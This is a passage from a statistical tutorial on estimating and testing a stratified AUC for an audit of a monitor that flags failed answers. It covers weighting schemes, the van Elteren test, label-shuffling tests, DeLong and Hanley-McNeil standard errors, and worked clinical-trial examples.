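The second result is that the estimator also approaches the average treatment effect in the whole population, provided the effects in very small strata don't vary too much. This result doesn't carry over to monitors, because it depends on randomization. When every patient has the same chance of treatment, the Mantel-Haenszel weights are roughly proportional to stratum size, so the weighted average is close to the population average. Failures aren't assigned at random, so their rate can differ between strata. In the constructed audit, the strata are equal in size, but their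 failure rates range from 2.5% to 50%, and their weights therefore range from 4.9 to 50. The weighted average is 0.615, while weighting by stratum size gives 0.675.

An auditor can therefore rely on the first result but not the second. The average is valid even if the AUC differs between strata, but its weights then need some other justification. Qiu and colleagues say their own first estimand may be hard to interpret clinically because it is unclear why the strata should have these particular weights.

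Schnuerch, Ocampo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Covariate-Adjusted Risk Differences in Small-Sample Clinical Trials*, add that the variance has to match the estimand. The same Mantel-Haenszel estimate can refer to the mix of patients who enrolled or to the wider population they came from. Inference about the wider population needs a different variance, because another trial would enroll a different mix. Their simulations of trials with at most 150 patients suggest that mismatches between variance and estimand contribute to excess false positives, in addition to the effect of small samples. The same question arises for failure weights, since a new sample of answers would distribute its failures differently over the strata.

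*Stratified proportional win‐fractions regression analysis* assumes that an effect is the same in all strata, so the choice of weights affects only the precision of the estimate. Without that assumption, the weights also determine what is being estimated. Dong, Hoaglin and colleagues consider stratum results more interpretable than the pooled one when the strata differ. In the audit, 0.615 correctly describes all within-stratum pairs taken together, but it is not the monitor's AUC in any of the four length strata.

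### Fixing the weights in advance

An auditor who has seen the results can report either 0.675 or 0.597 for the same monitor and give a respectable reason for the choice. Writing down the strata and the weighting rule before computing any of the monitor's AUCs prevents this. For trials, Schnuerch and colleagues likewise recommend that investigators specify the estimand first and then choose a method that targets it.

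Pair, van Elteren and failure weights depend only on the labels and the strata, so the auditor can calculate them before looking at the monitor's scores. Inverse-variance weights depend on the scores, so two monitors tested on the same 800 answers would get different weights, and part of the difference between their pooled AUCs could come from the weights alone.

Failure weights are a good default for an audit if the operators will set a separate threshold in each stratum, because the result describes the share of failures caught, averaged over false positive rates. They are also safer if the auditor labels non-failures at different rates in different strata. If the main question is whether the monitor has any information beyond length, van Elteren weights are more suitable because they give a precise estimate near chance level. Comparisons between audits should use weights from a fixed target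 population. Whichever weights are used, the report should list each stratum's AUC and number of failures, so that readers can see that the 0.80 among short answers is based on only five failures and can recompute the average with other weights.

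## How can one test whether a score ranks failures higher within strata?

A score unrelated to failure will rarely have a pooled within-stratum AUC of exactly 0.5, because some failures rank high or low by chance. An auditor therefore needs to know how often such a score would reach at least the monitor's 0.615. The usual method is the van Elteren test, whose null hypothesis is that failures and non-failures in the same stratum have the same distribution of scores. The p-value is the probability, under that hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one.

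### From ranks to a z-score

The test extends the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares two groups by ranking all their members together. Wilcoxon proposed ranking each stratum separately and adding up the results, and van Elteren later worked out how to weight them. The steps are:

1. Rank all $N_k$ cases in stratum k by the monitor's score, from lowest to highest, giving tied cases their average rank.
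2. Add up the failures' ranks to get $W_k$.
3. Subtract the sum expected by chance, which is the number of failures times the average rank, or $m_k(N_k+1)/2$.
4. Divide this excess by $N_k+1$, and add up the results from all strata.
5. Divide the total by its standard deviation under the null hypothesis.

In one formula,

$$z=\frac{\sum_k \dfrac{W_k-m_k(N_k+1)/2}{N_k+1}}{\sqrt{\sum_k \dfrac{m_k n_k}{12\,(N_k+1)}}}.$$

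The constructed audit gives these figures:

| Stratum | Failures' rank sum | Expected sum | Excess | Null standard deviation | z in this stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 795 | 502.5 | 292.5 | 127.8 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 2,062.5 | 1,507.5 | 555 | 215.6 | 2.57 |
| 3 | 4,980 | 4,020 | 960 | 327.4 | 2.93 |
| 4 (longest) | 10,550 | 10,050 | 500 | 409.3 | 1.22 |

The excesses add up to 2,307.5. Every stratum has 200 answers, so the divisor is always 201 and the weighted total is 11.48. Its standard deviation under the null hypothesis is 2.89, which gives z = 3.97 and a two-sided p-value of about 0.00007. The monitor's ranking among the longest answers would not be significant alone, but the combined evidence is stronger than that from any single stratum.

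The pooled AUC gives the same z. A stratum's excess equals $m_k n_k(A_k-\tfrac12)$, so dividing the weighted total by the sum of the van Elteren weights gives the pooled AUC minus 0.5. In the audit, this difference is 0.1145 and its null standard error is 0.0288, so their ratio, z, is again 3.97. Gasparyan and colleagues state the link between the two forms as a theorem.

SAS's *Van Elteren test for nonparametric two-way analysis* analyzes a trial of a urinary incontinence drug in 183 patients across three strata. The outcome is the percentage change in weekly episodes. The drug group's weighted rank sum is 40.68, compared with an expected 45.5, and the standard deviation is 1.924, so z is −2.51 and the two-sided p-value is 0.012. The sign is negative because patients on the drug tended to have larger reductions. The AUC is about 0.39, which is the probability that a patient on the drug had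 a higher value than a placebo patient in the same stratum.

Many patients in that trial tied at −100% because their episodes stopped completely. Ties make rank sums vary less, and without them the standard deviation would be 1.936. The correction for ties is small here, but it can be large for a monitor that gives only a few distinct scores, such as ratings from 1 to 5.

### Where the null variance comes from

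If failures and non-failures in a stratum have the same score distribution, any set of m ranks is as likely as any other to belong to the failures. Their rank sum then behaves like the sum of m numbers drawn without replacement from 1 to N, where N = m + n. The numbers from 1 to N have variance $(N^2-1)/12$. Drawing m of them with replacement would give a sum with m times that variance. Drawing without replacement multiplies this by $(N-m)/(N-1)$, so that

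$$\operatorname{Var}(W)=m\cdot\frac{N^2-1}{12}\cdot\frac{n}{N-1}=\frac{mn(N+1)}{12}.$$

The AUC is the rank sum, less a constant, divided by mn. Dividing the variance by $(mn)^2$ gives

$$\operatorname{Var}_0(\text{AUC})=\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}.$$

This formula doesn't use the scores. It gives a standard error of 0.131 in the shortest stratum and 0.041 in the longest. Kawaguchi, Koch and Wang point out in *Stratified Multivariate Mann-Whitney Estimators for the Comparison of Two Treatments* that the van Elteren weights are the reciprocals of these variances. The reciprocal is $12mn/(m+n+1)$, and the 12 cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to one. These weights therefore give the smallest variance when a monitor ranks at random.

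The smallest variance doesn't guarantee the largest z. Other weights also give valid tests if the auditor uses the matching null standard error:

| Weights | Pooled AUC | Null standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Elteren | 0.615 | 0.0288 | 3.97 |
| Failure | 0.597 | 0.0298 | 3.25 |
| Equal | 0.675 | 0.0415 | 4.22 |

Equal weights do best here because the monitor ranks failures best in the strata with few of them. Van Elteren weights would be best if the failures had the same small advantage in every stratum. *Nonparametric tests for umbrella alternatives in stratified datasets* (Larock, 2023) attributes this result to van Elteren and explicitly states the assumption of equal effects.

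Kim, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics*, return to the problem of weighting strata of unequal size in trials. They divide each rank by the stratum size plus one, to put small and large strata on the same scale, and average the scaled ranks of the treated patients in each stratum. They then compare two weighting schemes that van Elteren proposed. The first multiplies each stratum's average by its number of treated patients, which gives the familiar test. The second multiplies the average by (stratum size + 1) / (number of controls), and a little algebra shows that this weights the stratum AUCs equally.

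The second scheme has an advantage when the monitor ranks failures higher in some strata and lower in others, because its result in a very large audit doesn't depend on how many failures and non-failures each stratum contains. The familiar scheme did better in the simulations by Kim and colleagues, but these measured how well the tests detect individual treatment effects of different sizes, so they are only indirect evidence about monitors.

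### Shuffling labels instead of using a formula

The z-score relies on a normal approximation. An exact test requires only that every set of ranks be equally likely under the null hypothesis. The auditor keeps the scores fixed, shuffles the failure labels within each stratum so that its number of failures stays the same, and recomputes the pooled AUC. The one-sided p-value is the share of all possible relabelings, including the actual one, that give a pooled AUC at least as high as the observed one.

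The shortest stratum alone allows about 2.5 billion relabelings, so the auditor draws a random sample of them. The usual p-value calculation adds one to both the number of results at least as extreme as the observed one and the number of shuffles, so 10,000 shuffles can't give a p-value below about 0.0001. The normal approximation gives a one-sided p-value of 0.00004 for the audit, so 10,000 shuffles would probably produce no result as extreme as the observed one. *Accurate and efficient P-values for rank-based independence tests with clustered data* uses a saddlepoint approximation, a refinement of the normal one, to estimate permutation p-values without simulation.

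The argument doesn't require random assignment of the labels. Hodges and Lehmann (1962), in *Rank Methods for Combination of Independent Experiments in Analysis of Variance*, note that such tests also apply to random samples from different populations. The null distribution is then conditional on the observed values, here the scores.

Shuffling is preferable when the audit has few failures. Suppose there are two strata of ten answers each, with one failure in the first and two in the second, and the monitor ranks all three at the top of their strata. Of the 10 × 45 = 450 possible relabelings, only the actual one puts every failure at the top, so the exact one-sided p-value is 0.0022, while the normal approximation gives 0.0045. The approximation can be good with somewhat more data. Hodges and Lehmann computed exact probabilities for a related rank test on 21 subjects in five blocks, and their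 normal approximation was off by at most 0.0011 for p-values between about 0.01 and 0.03. For the 800 answers in the audit, the two methods should agree closely.

Shuffling also handles ties without a correction, and it works for statistics that have no convenient variance formula. But it treats the cases in a stratum as interchangeable. If the audit includes several answers to each question, and answers to the same question tend to fail together and get similar scores, shuffling individual labels breaks up these groups and makes the p-value too small.

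### What shuffling within length strata can miss

The test is exact for the stratum label, but a monitor that only measures length can still rank failures slightly higher within strata, as generation length did in the experiments by Braun and colleagues, with a within-stratum AUC of 0.524. At that AUC in the constructed audit, the monitor's z would average 0.83, and a one-sided test at the 5% level would wrongly indicate information beyond length about 21% of the time. Shuffling doesn't prevent this, because it removes the remaining link between length and failure only from the shuffled data.

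*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) examines this problem. It describes strong guarantees for a discrete conditioning variable, but finds that for a continuous one the test's validity needs further conditions. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, a later paper with the same main title, bound the error when the bins depend on the data. For a score unrelated to failure at any fixed length, the probability of a p-value at or below α is at most α + δ, where

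$$\delta=4\sum_k (N_k-1)\,a_k\,b_k.$$

Here $a_k$ is the largest total variation distance between the score distributions at any two lengths in stratum k, and $b_k$ is the largest difference between the failure rates at any two lengths. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Because the bound multiplies $a_k$ by $b_k$, shuffling is safe if, within each stratum, either the score distribution or the failure rate is the same at every length.

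The bound is uninformative for strata as wide as the audit's. If both differences are 0.1 in every stratum, δ is about 32, while no probability can exceed 1. If the auditor instead sorts the 800 answers into 400 neighboring pairs, and both differences shrink to 0.001, δ is 0.0016. Because the bound covers the worst case, the test may not fail badly with wide strata, but a small p-value from four wide strata still doesn't prove that the score contains information beyond length. Chen and colleagues allow the auditor to choose the bins after seeing the lengths, but not after seeing the scores or the failure labels.

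### What ranking within strata loses

Narrow strata have a cost of their own. Ranking each stratum separately discards all comparisons between strata, and when strata are very small those comparisons contain much of the information. Hodges and Lehmann measured the loss for normally distributed data in which the treatment shifts every value by the same amount. They compared van Elteren's test with a t-test that adjusts for the blocks. With blocks of equal size k, the relative efficiency is

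$$e_k=\frac{3}{\pi}\cdot\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

The efficiency is 0.637 for blocks of two, 0.796 for blocks of five and 0.868 for blocks of ten, and it approaches 0.955 as blocks grow. An efficiency of 0.637 means that the rank test needs about 157 subjects to match a t-test with 100. For the audit's strata of 200, the efficiency is 0.950, so the loss from ranking each stratum separately is negligible.

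They handle small blocks by aligning the data before ranking. The analyst subtracts each block's mean from its observations, ignoring the treatment labels, then ranks all the residuals together and adds up the ranks of one group. To get a p-value, the analyst still shuffles labels only within blocks. In their example, 12 observations lie in three blocks, and treatment A's aligned ranks add up to 47, where the maximum possible is 49. Of the 180 equally likely relabelings, five give a sum of 47 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 0.028. Van Elteren's test on the same data gives a p-value of 7/180, or 0.039.

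Mehrotra, Lu and Li (2010), in *Rank-Based Analyses of Stratified Experiments*, reviewed alternatives to van Elteren's test and separated methods that rank within strata from those that rank aligned data. Larock reports that they found the Hodges–Lehmann estimate robust for alignment across different distributions. This estimate is the median of all pairwise averages in a stratum, so a few extreme scores move it less than they move the mean. *Stratified two‐sample design*, a review of nonparametric methods, lists the aligned rank test among the most promising for small samples and adds a permutation version.

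Aligned ranks are less suitable for an audit that reports a within-stratum AUC. They depend on the scale of the scores, so taking logarithms can change the result, and they compare residuals of cases from different strata. They can also align badly when failure rates differ between strata. Suppose the monitor adds one point to every failure's score. This raises the mean of the shortest stratum, where 2.5% of answers are failures, by 0.025 points and the mean of the longest stratum by 0.5. After alignment, a failure among the longest answers is only 0.525 points above a typical non-failure among the shortest, instead of one point. The shuffled p-value remains valid for the null hypothesis of identical distributions, but the test can lose power. Hodges and Lehmann expected the benefit of alignment to disappear when there are only a few large blocks, so the auditor has little reason to accept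 these drawbacks.

### Identical distributions and an AUC of 0.5

So far the null hypothesis has been that failures and non-failures have identical score distributions within each stratum. This implies an AUC of 0.5, but the AUC can also be 0.5 when the distributions differ. For example, a monitor might give blatant failures very high scores and subtle failures very low ones, with non-failures in between. If the two kinds of failure are equally common, the AUC is 0.5 even though the score contains a lot of information.

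Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, simulated an extreme case of this kind. Two groups of 1,000 had normally distributed values with the same mean but standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. Over 10,000 repetitions, the AUC averaged 0.500, with a standard deviation of 0.0155. The null formula, which assumes identical distributions, gives 0.0129. A nominal 5% test that used this formula would therefore find a difference about 10% of the time, although the true AUC is 0.5.

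Unequal group sizes can make the error much larger. The audit's shortest stratum has five failures and 195 non-failures. If each failure were equally likely to score above or below all the non-failures, the true AUC would be 0.5 and the observed AUC could only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. With the null standard error of 0.131, values of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 would be significant at the 5% level, and one of these would occur 37.5% of the time. If the failures' scores were this scattered in every stratum, the pooled test would wrongly reject an AUC of 0.5 about 17% of the time. If instead the non-failures' scores were the scattered ones in the shortest stratum, the AUC would vary much less than the null standard error implies, and the test there would almost never reject.

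Comparing the observed AUC with AUCs computed after shuffling the labels has the same problem. Shuffling gives failures and non-failures the same score distribution, so the test is exact for the hypothesis that the distributions are identical, but not for the hypothesis that the AUC is 0.5.

The Wilcoxon test's false positive rate is guaranteed only when the two distributions are identical, so the traditional null hypothesis that they are identical is still useful. Grendár argues that this hypothesis is wrong and that the test really tests whether the AUC is 0.5, partly because van Dantzig proved in 1951 that with enough data it detects any AUC other than 0.5 and, at small significance levels, no other kind of difference. That proof covers what the test can detect, not its false positive rate. An auditor who wants to know whether the scores contain any information within strata can use the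 van Elteren test, and a small p-value is evidence that they do. To claim that the monitor ranks failures higher on average, the auditor needs a standard error that remains valid when the distributions differ, such as the one Grendár estimates from the placement values. The two approaches can disagree near the significance threshold. In a chronic-pain trial that Kawaguchi and colleagues analyze, the van Elteren p-value is 0.0486 but the 95% interval for the pooled AUC includes 0.5.

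A significant stratified test also doesn't show that failures have higher scores overall. *Success-Odds* (2020) illustrates this with three unusual dice, where die 1 beats die 2, die 2 beats die 3, and die 3 beats die 1, each with probability 0.57. In three strata, therapy A has the outcomes of dice 1, 2 and 3, and therapy B those of dice 2, 3 and 1. A wins with probability 0.57 in every stratum, but both therapies use the same three dice, so their distributions averaged over the strata are identical and give an AUC of 0.5. *Success-Odds* calls the stratified result paradoxical and asks for different procedures. However, 0.57 is the right value for an auditor who wants to compare answers of similar length, because averaging the distributions brings back the comparisons across strata that stratification removed.

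### Choosing the score's direction from the results

An auditor may not know in advance whether a high value of a score, such as an internal measurement of a language model, should indicate failure. Reversing the score turns an AUC of 0.42 into 0.58, so an auditor who reports whichever is larger, the AUC or 1 minus the AUC, will always report at least 0.5, even if the score is unrelated to failure.

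The reported value can then never be below 0.5, even for a useless score. Under the null hypothesis, the pooled AUC in the audit is approximately normal around 0.5 with a standard error of 0.0288. The average distance of a normal variable from its mean is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, standard errors. The larger of the two values therefore averages

$$0.5+0.80\times 0.0288\approx 0.523.$$

In the shortest stratum alone, which has five failures, the average AUC would be 0.605. Choosing the direction separately in each stratum is worse than choosing it once, because every stratum then adds its own upward bias. With van Elteren weights, a useless score would get a pooled AUC of about 0.543 on average. A single choice adds little bias when a monitor's true AUC is well above 0.5, because chance rarely pushes its observed AUC below 0.5. The error matters most for weak scores, which are the ones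 the auditor most needs to test.

If the auditor picks the direction that looks better and then runs a one-sided test at the 5% level, the false positive rate also rises to 10%. A two-sided test corrects the false positive rate but not the reported AUC. The simplest solution is to fix the direction before looking at the labels. The auditor can also choose it on one part of the data and calculate the AUC on the rest, though this leaves fewer failures for the test. If the AUC then comes out at 0.40, the auditor should report 0.40 rather than flipping it to 0.60, because a reviewer who reads the highest-scoring answers first would tend to find failures later than one who reads in random order.

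Trying several scores causes a similar bias. If an auditor tests 20 independent useless scores and may reverse each one, the best pooled AUC will exceed 0.56 about half the time. To account for this kind of selection, Kim and colleagues standardize several rank statistics, take the largest, and compare it with the distribution of that maximum under random treatment labels. An auditor can do the same by repeating the whole search, including any reversals, after every shuffle of the labels.

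Their example shows why people want to try more than one statistic. In a trial of a training course with 233 teachers, the lower bound on the share who benefited ranged from 21% to 52%, depending on how strongly the statistic emphasized the highest ranks. The combined test gave a bound of 50%, and the researchers didn't have to guess the best statistic in advance.

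## How is the standard error of the pooled AUC calculated?

The van Elteren test shows that the audit's pooled AUC of 0.615 is very unlikely to come from a useless score, but it doesn't show how precise that estimate is. The standard error measures this precision. It is the typical distance between an estimate and its estimand over repeated samples, and an approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. To calculate the standard error, the auditor finds the variance of the AUC in each stratum and combines these variances using the weights.

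### The variance in one stratum

The AUC is an average over pairs, but the pairs are not independent observations because they share cases. The audit's longest stratum has 10,000 pairs and an AUC of 0.55. If those pairs were independent, the standard error would be 0.005. It is actually about 0.041, eight times as large. Each failure in this stratum belongs to 100 pairs, so one failure with an unusually low score can put all 100 in the wrong order.

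The usual solution comes from DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. Their method replaces the pairs with one number per case, the placement value:

1. For each failure i, compute $F_i$, the share of non-failures that it outranks. For each non-failure j, compute $G_j$, the share of failures that outrank it. Ties count one half.
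2. Compute the sample variance of the $F_i$ and, separately, of the $G_j$.
3. Divide the first variance by m and the second by n, and add the results.

Both sets of placement values have the AUC, A, as their mean, so the formula is

$$v=\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{\sum_i (F_i-A)^2}{m-1}+\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sum_j (G_j-A)^2}{n-1}.$$

The six cases from Sudjianto and Liu are few enough to do by hand. Ignoring the clusters, their AUC is 8/9, or 0.889.

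| Case | Score | Placement value | Squared distance from 0.889 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.9 | 1 | 0.0123 |
| Failure | 0.8 | 1 | 0.0123 |
| Failure | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.0494 |
| Non-failure | 0.7 | 0.667 | 0.0494 |
| Non-failure | 0.4 | 1 | 0.0123 |
| Non-failure | 0.3 | 1 | 0.0123 |

The squared distances add up to 0.0741 in each group. Dividing by 2 gives a variance of 0.0370, and dividing by 3 gives 0.0123. The two groups together give 0.0247, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.157. Treating the nine pairs as independent would have given 0.105. The 95% interval runs from 0.58 to 1.20, which is impossible for an AUC and a reminder that the method is meant for larger samples. (An interval calculated on the logit scale can't go above 1.)

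Gasparyan and colleagues show that placement values can be calculated from ranks, without comparing all the pairs. The calculation subtracts a case's rank within its own group from its rank among all cases, then divides by the size of the other group. The failure at 0.6 ranks third overall and first among failures, so its placement value is (3 − 1)/3. For a non-failure, the result is the share of failures that it outranks, which is 1 minus $G_j$ and has the same variance as $G_j$.

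One term in the formula accounts for chance in which failures were sampled, and the other for chance in which non-failures were sampled. Adding more cases of one kind reduces only that kind's term. The audit's shortest stratum has 5 failures and 195 non-failures, and its standard error is 0.120. Even with unlimited non-failures, it would be about 0.119.

Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025) prove in *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics* that DeLong's interval and an older one by Sen are the same. Some of the literature treats them as competing methods, and at least one study compared their performance.

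### When only the counts and the AUC are known

DeLong's method needs the individual scores. Published results often include only an AUC and the numbers of failures and non-failures, and the constructed audit doesn't have individual scores either. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, provide an approximation for this situation. They start from an exact expression for the variance when there are no ties:

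$$v=\frac{A(1-A)+(m-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{mn}.$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random failures both outrank the same random non-failure, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random failure outranks two random non-failures. Both depend on the score distributions. If the scores follow negative exponential distributions, however, they depend only on the AUC:

$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

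In the audit's shortest stratum, A is 0.80, so $Q_1$ is 0.667 and $Q_2$ is 0.711. The three terms of the numerator are 0.16, 0.11 and 13.80. Dividing their sum by the number of pairs, 975, gives 0.0144, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.120. The same calculation gives standard errors of 0.078, 0.051 and 0.041 in the other three strata.

Real scores rarely follow exponential distributions, but Hanley and McNeil found that normal and gamma distributions with the same AUC have similar standard errors. In their main example, one reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 of them abnormal, on a scale from 1 to 5. The AUC is 0.893. The approximation gives a standard error of 0.032, DeLong's method applied to the same ratings gives 0.031, and a fitted normal model gives 0.030.

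*Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance* (Cleves, 2002) compared the Hanley–McNeil and DeLong methods, along with an earlier one by Bamber, on 5,000 simulated datasets for each of 100 combinations of sample size, separation between the groups and relative spread. With continuous scores and more than about 30 cases per group, the three methods differed little. When the scores could take only four, six or eight values, the Hanley–McNeil standard errors were always larger than the other two and often too large. DeLong's method is therefore the better choice for a monitor that gives ratings from 1 to 5.

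The approximation can also give a standard error that is far too small, because it doesn't account for unusual score distributions. In the earlier example of five scattered failures, each equally likely to score above or below all 195 non-failures, the true standard error is 0.224, but the Hanley–McNeil formula gives 0.131. DeLong's method would usually reflect the extra spread, because each of the five failures would have a placement value of 0 or 1. An auditor who has the scores has no reason to use the approximation, except when planning an audit.

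### Combining the strata

If the strata are independent, the variance of a weighted average is the sum of the stratum variances, each multiplied by its squared weight:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat A)=\sum_k w_k^2\,v_k.$$

Gasparyan and colleagues use this formula with DeLong's variance in each stratum. In the audit, with the Hanley–McNeil variances, it gives:

| Stratum | AUC | Standard error | Pair weight | Share of pooled variance, pair weights | Share of pooled variance, equal weights |
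|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 0.80 | 0.120 | 4.8% | 4% | 58% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.078 | 13.8% | 14% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.051 | 31.8% | 32% | 11% |
| 4 (longest) | 0.55 | 0.041 | 49.6% | 50% | 7% |

With pair weights, the four terms add up to 0.00082, and the pooled standard error is 0.0286. (The rounded standard errors in the table give 0.0287.) The 95% interval is 0.615 ± 0.056, or 0.558 to 0.671. Other weights give other intervals:

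| Weights | Pooled AUC | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, van Elteren | 0.615 | 0.0286 | 0.558 to 0.671 |
| Failure | 0.597 | 0.0296 | 0.539 to 0.655 |
| Equal | 0.675 | 0.0393 | 0.598 to 0.752 |
| Deployment mix of answers (40%, 30%, 20%, 10%) | 0.715 | 0.0545 | 0.608 to 0.822 |

The last interval is almost twice as wide as the first because 40% of the weight is on a stratum with five failures. That stratum accounts for 78% of the variance. All four intervals exclude 0.5, but they are for four different quantities, so their overlap doesn't mean the schemes agree.

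The formula has no covariance terms because it assumes that the strata are independent. DeLong's variance also assumes that the cases within a stratum are independent. Neither assumption holds if the audit contains several answers to each question, because answers to a hard question tend to fail together, even if their lengths put them in different strata. As an extreme example, duplicating every row of the dataset would shrink the calculated standard error by about 30% without adding any information.

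Independence also makes it easy to compare two strata, because the variance of the difference between their AUCs is the sum of the two variances. The AUCs of the shortest and longest strata differ by 0.25, with a standard error of 0.127, so z is 1.97 and the p-value is about 0.049. Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, use the square of this statistic to search for subgroups in which a model performs differently. They warn that estimates are likely to be biased if the same data are used to find the subgroups and measure performance in them. The p-value of 0.049 has a similar problem, since these two strata attract attention because their AUCs are furthest apart. Cochran's test, which uses all four strata, gave a p-value of 0.09.

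### Why the test's standard error cannot supply the interval

The van Elteren test's standard error is not suitable for the confidence interval, even though in the audit it is 0.0288, almost identical to the 0.0286 above. It comes from the null variance, which holds only if failures and non-failures have the same score distribution. That makes the AUC 0.5, and a confidence interval has to cover other values too. Kawaguchi and colleagues list this as a limitation of the van Elteren test, which has no confidence interval of its own.

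The two standard errors agree in the audit because most of the weight is on strata with AUCs fairly close to 0.5. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives the null variance when the AUC is exactly 0.5, but the two variances differ when the AUC is further away. If the AUC in the longest stratum were 0.90, the Hanley–McNeil standard error would be 0.023, giving an interval of 0.86 to 0.94. The null standard error would still be 0.041, giving an interval of 0.82 to 0.98.

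Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore keep the van Elteren weights but estimate the variance without assuming the null hypothesis. They illustrate the method with the chronic-pain trial mentioned earlier, in which 193 patients received a test treatment or a control. Two centers and four diagnoses form eight strata of 10 to 34 patients. After four weeks, patients rated their pain status on a five-point scale from excellent to poor. The AUC here is the probability that a treated patient has a better rating than a control patient in the same stratum.

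| Center and diagnosis | Patients | AUC | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, A | 28 | 0.492 | 0.106 |
| I, B | 34 | 0.595 | 0.096 |
| I, C | 19 | 0.839 | 0.092 |
| I, D | 33 | 0.601 | 0.096 |
| II, A | 27 | 0.469 | 0.105 |
| II, B | 24 | 0.529 | 0.115 |
| II, C | 10 | 0.604 | 0.181 |
| II, D | 18 | 0.600 | 0.126 |

The van Elteren test gives a p-value of 0.0486, which is significant at the 5% level. The pooled AUC is 0.5804 with a standard error of 0.0417, but its 95% interval, 0.4988 to 0.6621, includes 0.5. The test's z-score implies a standard error of 0.0408 under the null hypothesis. The test and the interval disagree because these two standard errors differ by 2%.

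Both results are valid because the test and the interval are used to answer different questions. An auditor who plans to report both should decide beforehand which one will determine the conclusion.

### When the weights are random too

The formula for the pooled variance treats the weights as fixed numbers. This is correct for equal weights and for target-population weights that the auditor sets in advance, but pair, van Elteren and failure weights depend on how many failures the sample contains in each stratum. Another sample of 800 answers might have 8 failures among the shortest answers instead of 5, which would give that stratum more weight.

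Random changes in the weights add variance only if the stratum AUCs differ. If the monitor had an AUC of 0.6 in every stratum, the average would be 0.6 with any weights.

For pair weights, one can calculate the addition by treating the pooled AUC as a ratio, the number of correctly ordered within-stratum pairs divided by the number of all within-stratum pairs. Both counts vary from sample to sample. Averaged over all possible pairs of cases, they are U-statistics, and the theory of ratios of U-statistics leads to a simple rule. The first step is to count each case's correctly ordered pairs and subtract the number expected from the pooled AUC, which is $\hat A$ times the number of pairs the case belongs to. The second is to square these differences, add them up, and divide by the square of the total number of pairs.

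In Sudjianto and Liu's example, two clusters together contain four within-cluster pairs. Three of the pairs are in the right order, so the pooled AUC is 0.75.

| Case | Pairs | Correct | Expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Failure, 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Non-failure, 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Failure, 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Non-failure, 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
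| Non-failure, 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The squared differences add up to 1.25. Dividing by 4² gives a variance of 0.078 and a standard error of 0.28. DeLong's formula would fail here because each cluster has a group with only one case, so the formula would divide by zero. The ratio method does give a standard error, but six cases are far too few for it to be reliable.

A little algebra separates the two sources of variance:

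$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat A)\approx\sum_k w_k^2 v_k+\sum_k w_k^2\left(\frac{1}{m_k}+\frac{1}{n_k}\right)(A_k-\hat A)^2.$$

The first sum is the earlier formula. The second accounts for random weights and is zero when all stratum AUCs are equal. For failure weights, the term $1/n_k$ drops out because the number of non-failures doesn't affect the weights. In that case, the auditor simply measures the spread of the failures' placement values around the pooled AUC instead of around the AUC of their own stratum.

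In the constructed audit, the addition raises the standard error from 0.0286 to 0.0295 with pair weights and from 0.0296 to 0.0301 with failure weights. The true increase is smaller, because the audit fixes the size of each stratum at 200 and only the failure counts vary by chance. Each end of the pair-weighted interval moves by at most about 0.002.

If the auditor estimates the deployment shares from a sample of traffic with $R$ logged answers, their sampling error adds $\sum_k q_k(A_k-\hat A)^2/R$ to the variance. For the mix in the table and 500 logged answers, this raises the standard error from 0.0545 to 0.0547.

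The addition matters more in the pain trial. With fixed weights, the eight published stratum standard errors give a pooled standard error of 0.0390 and a confidence interval of 0.504 to 0.657. The formula of Kawaguchi and colleagues also accounts for the weights being random, which raises the standard error to 0.0417 and moves the lower limit below 0.5. Two thirds of the addition comes from one stratum of 19 patients with an AUC of 0.839.

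That addition is probably too large. The formula uses the observed differences between strata, which can be sizable by chance when the stratum standard errors are around 0.1. If all eight true AUCs were equal, the correct addition would be zero, but noise alone would produce an estimated addition slightly larger than the one in the trial. On the other hand, the published stratum standard errors are a little too small, because they correspond to dividing by the group sizes instead of the group sizes minus one. DeLong's version with fixed weights gives a standard error of 0.0407 and a lower confidence limit of 0.5006. Whether the interval includes 0.5 therefore depends on technical conventions, so the trial is best treated as a borderline case.

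An auditor should include the addition when describing the population from which the answers came, but can treat the weights as fixed when describing the monitor's average performance for the mix of failures in this audit. The formula doesn't cover inverse-variance weights, which also change with the monitor's scores.

Randomness in the numbers of cases and controls matters much less for a single AUC, because there are no weights for it to change. Kampf and colleagues derived an interval that allows for this randomness and compared it with DeLong's in simulations where each label was random. With 200 test cases and 10 predictors, the average widths were 0.133 and 0.138. With 2,000 test cases, they were 0.0428 and 0.0429.

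### Cross-validation as a parallel case

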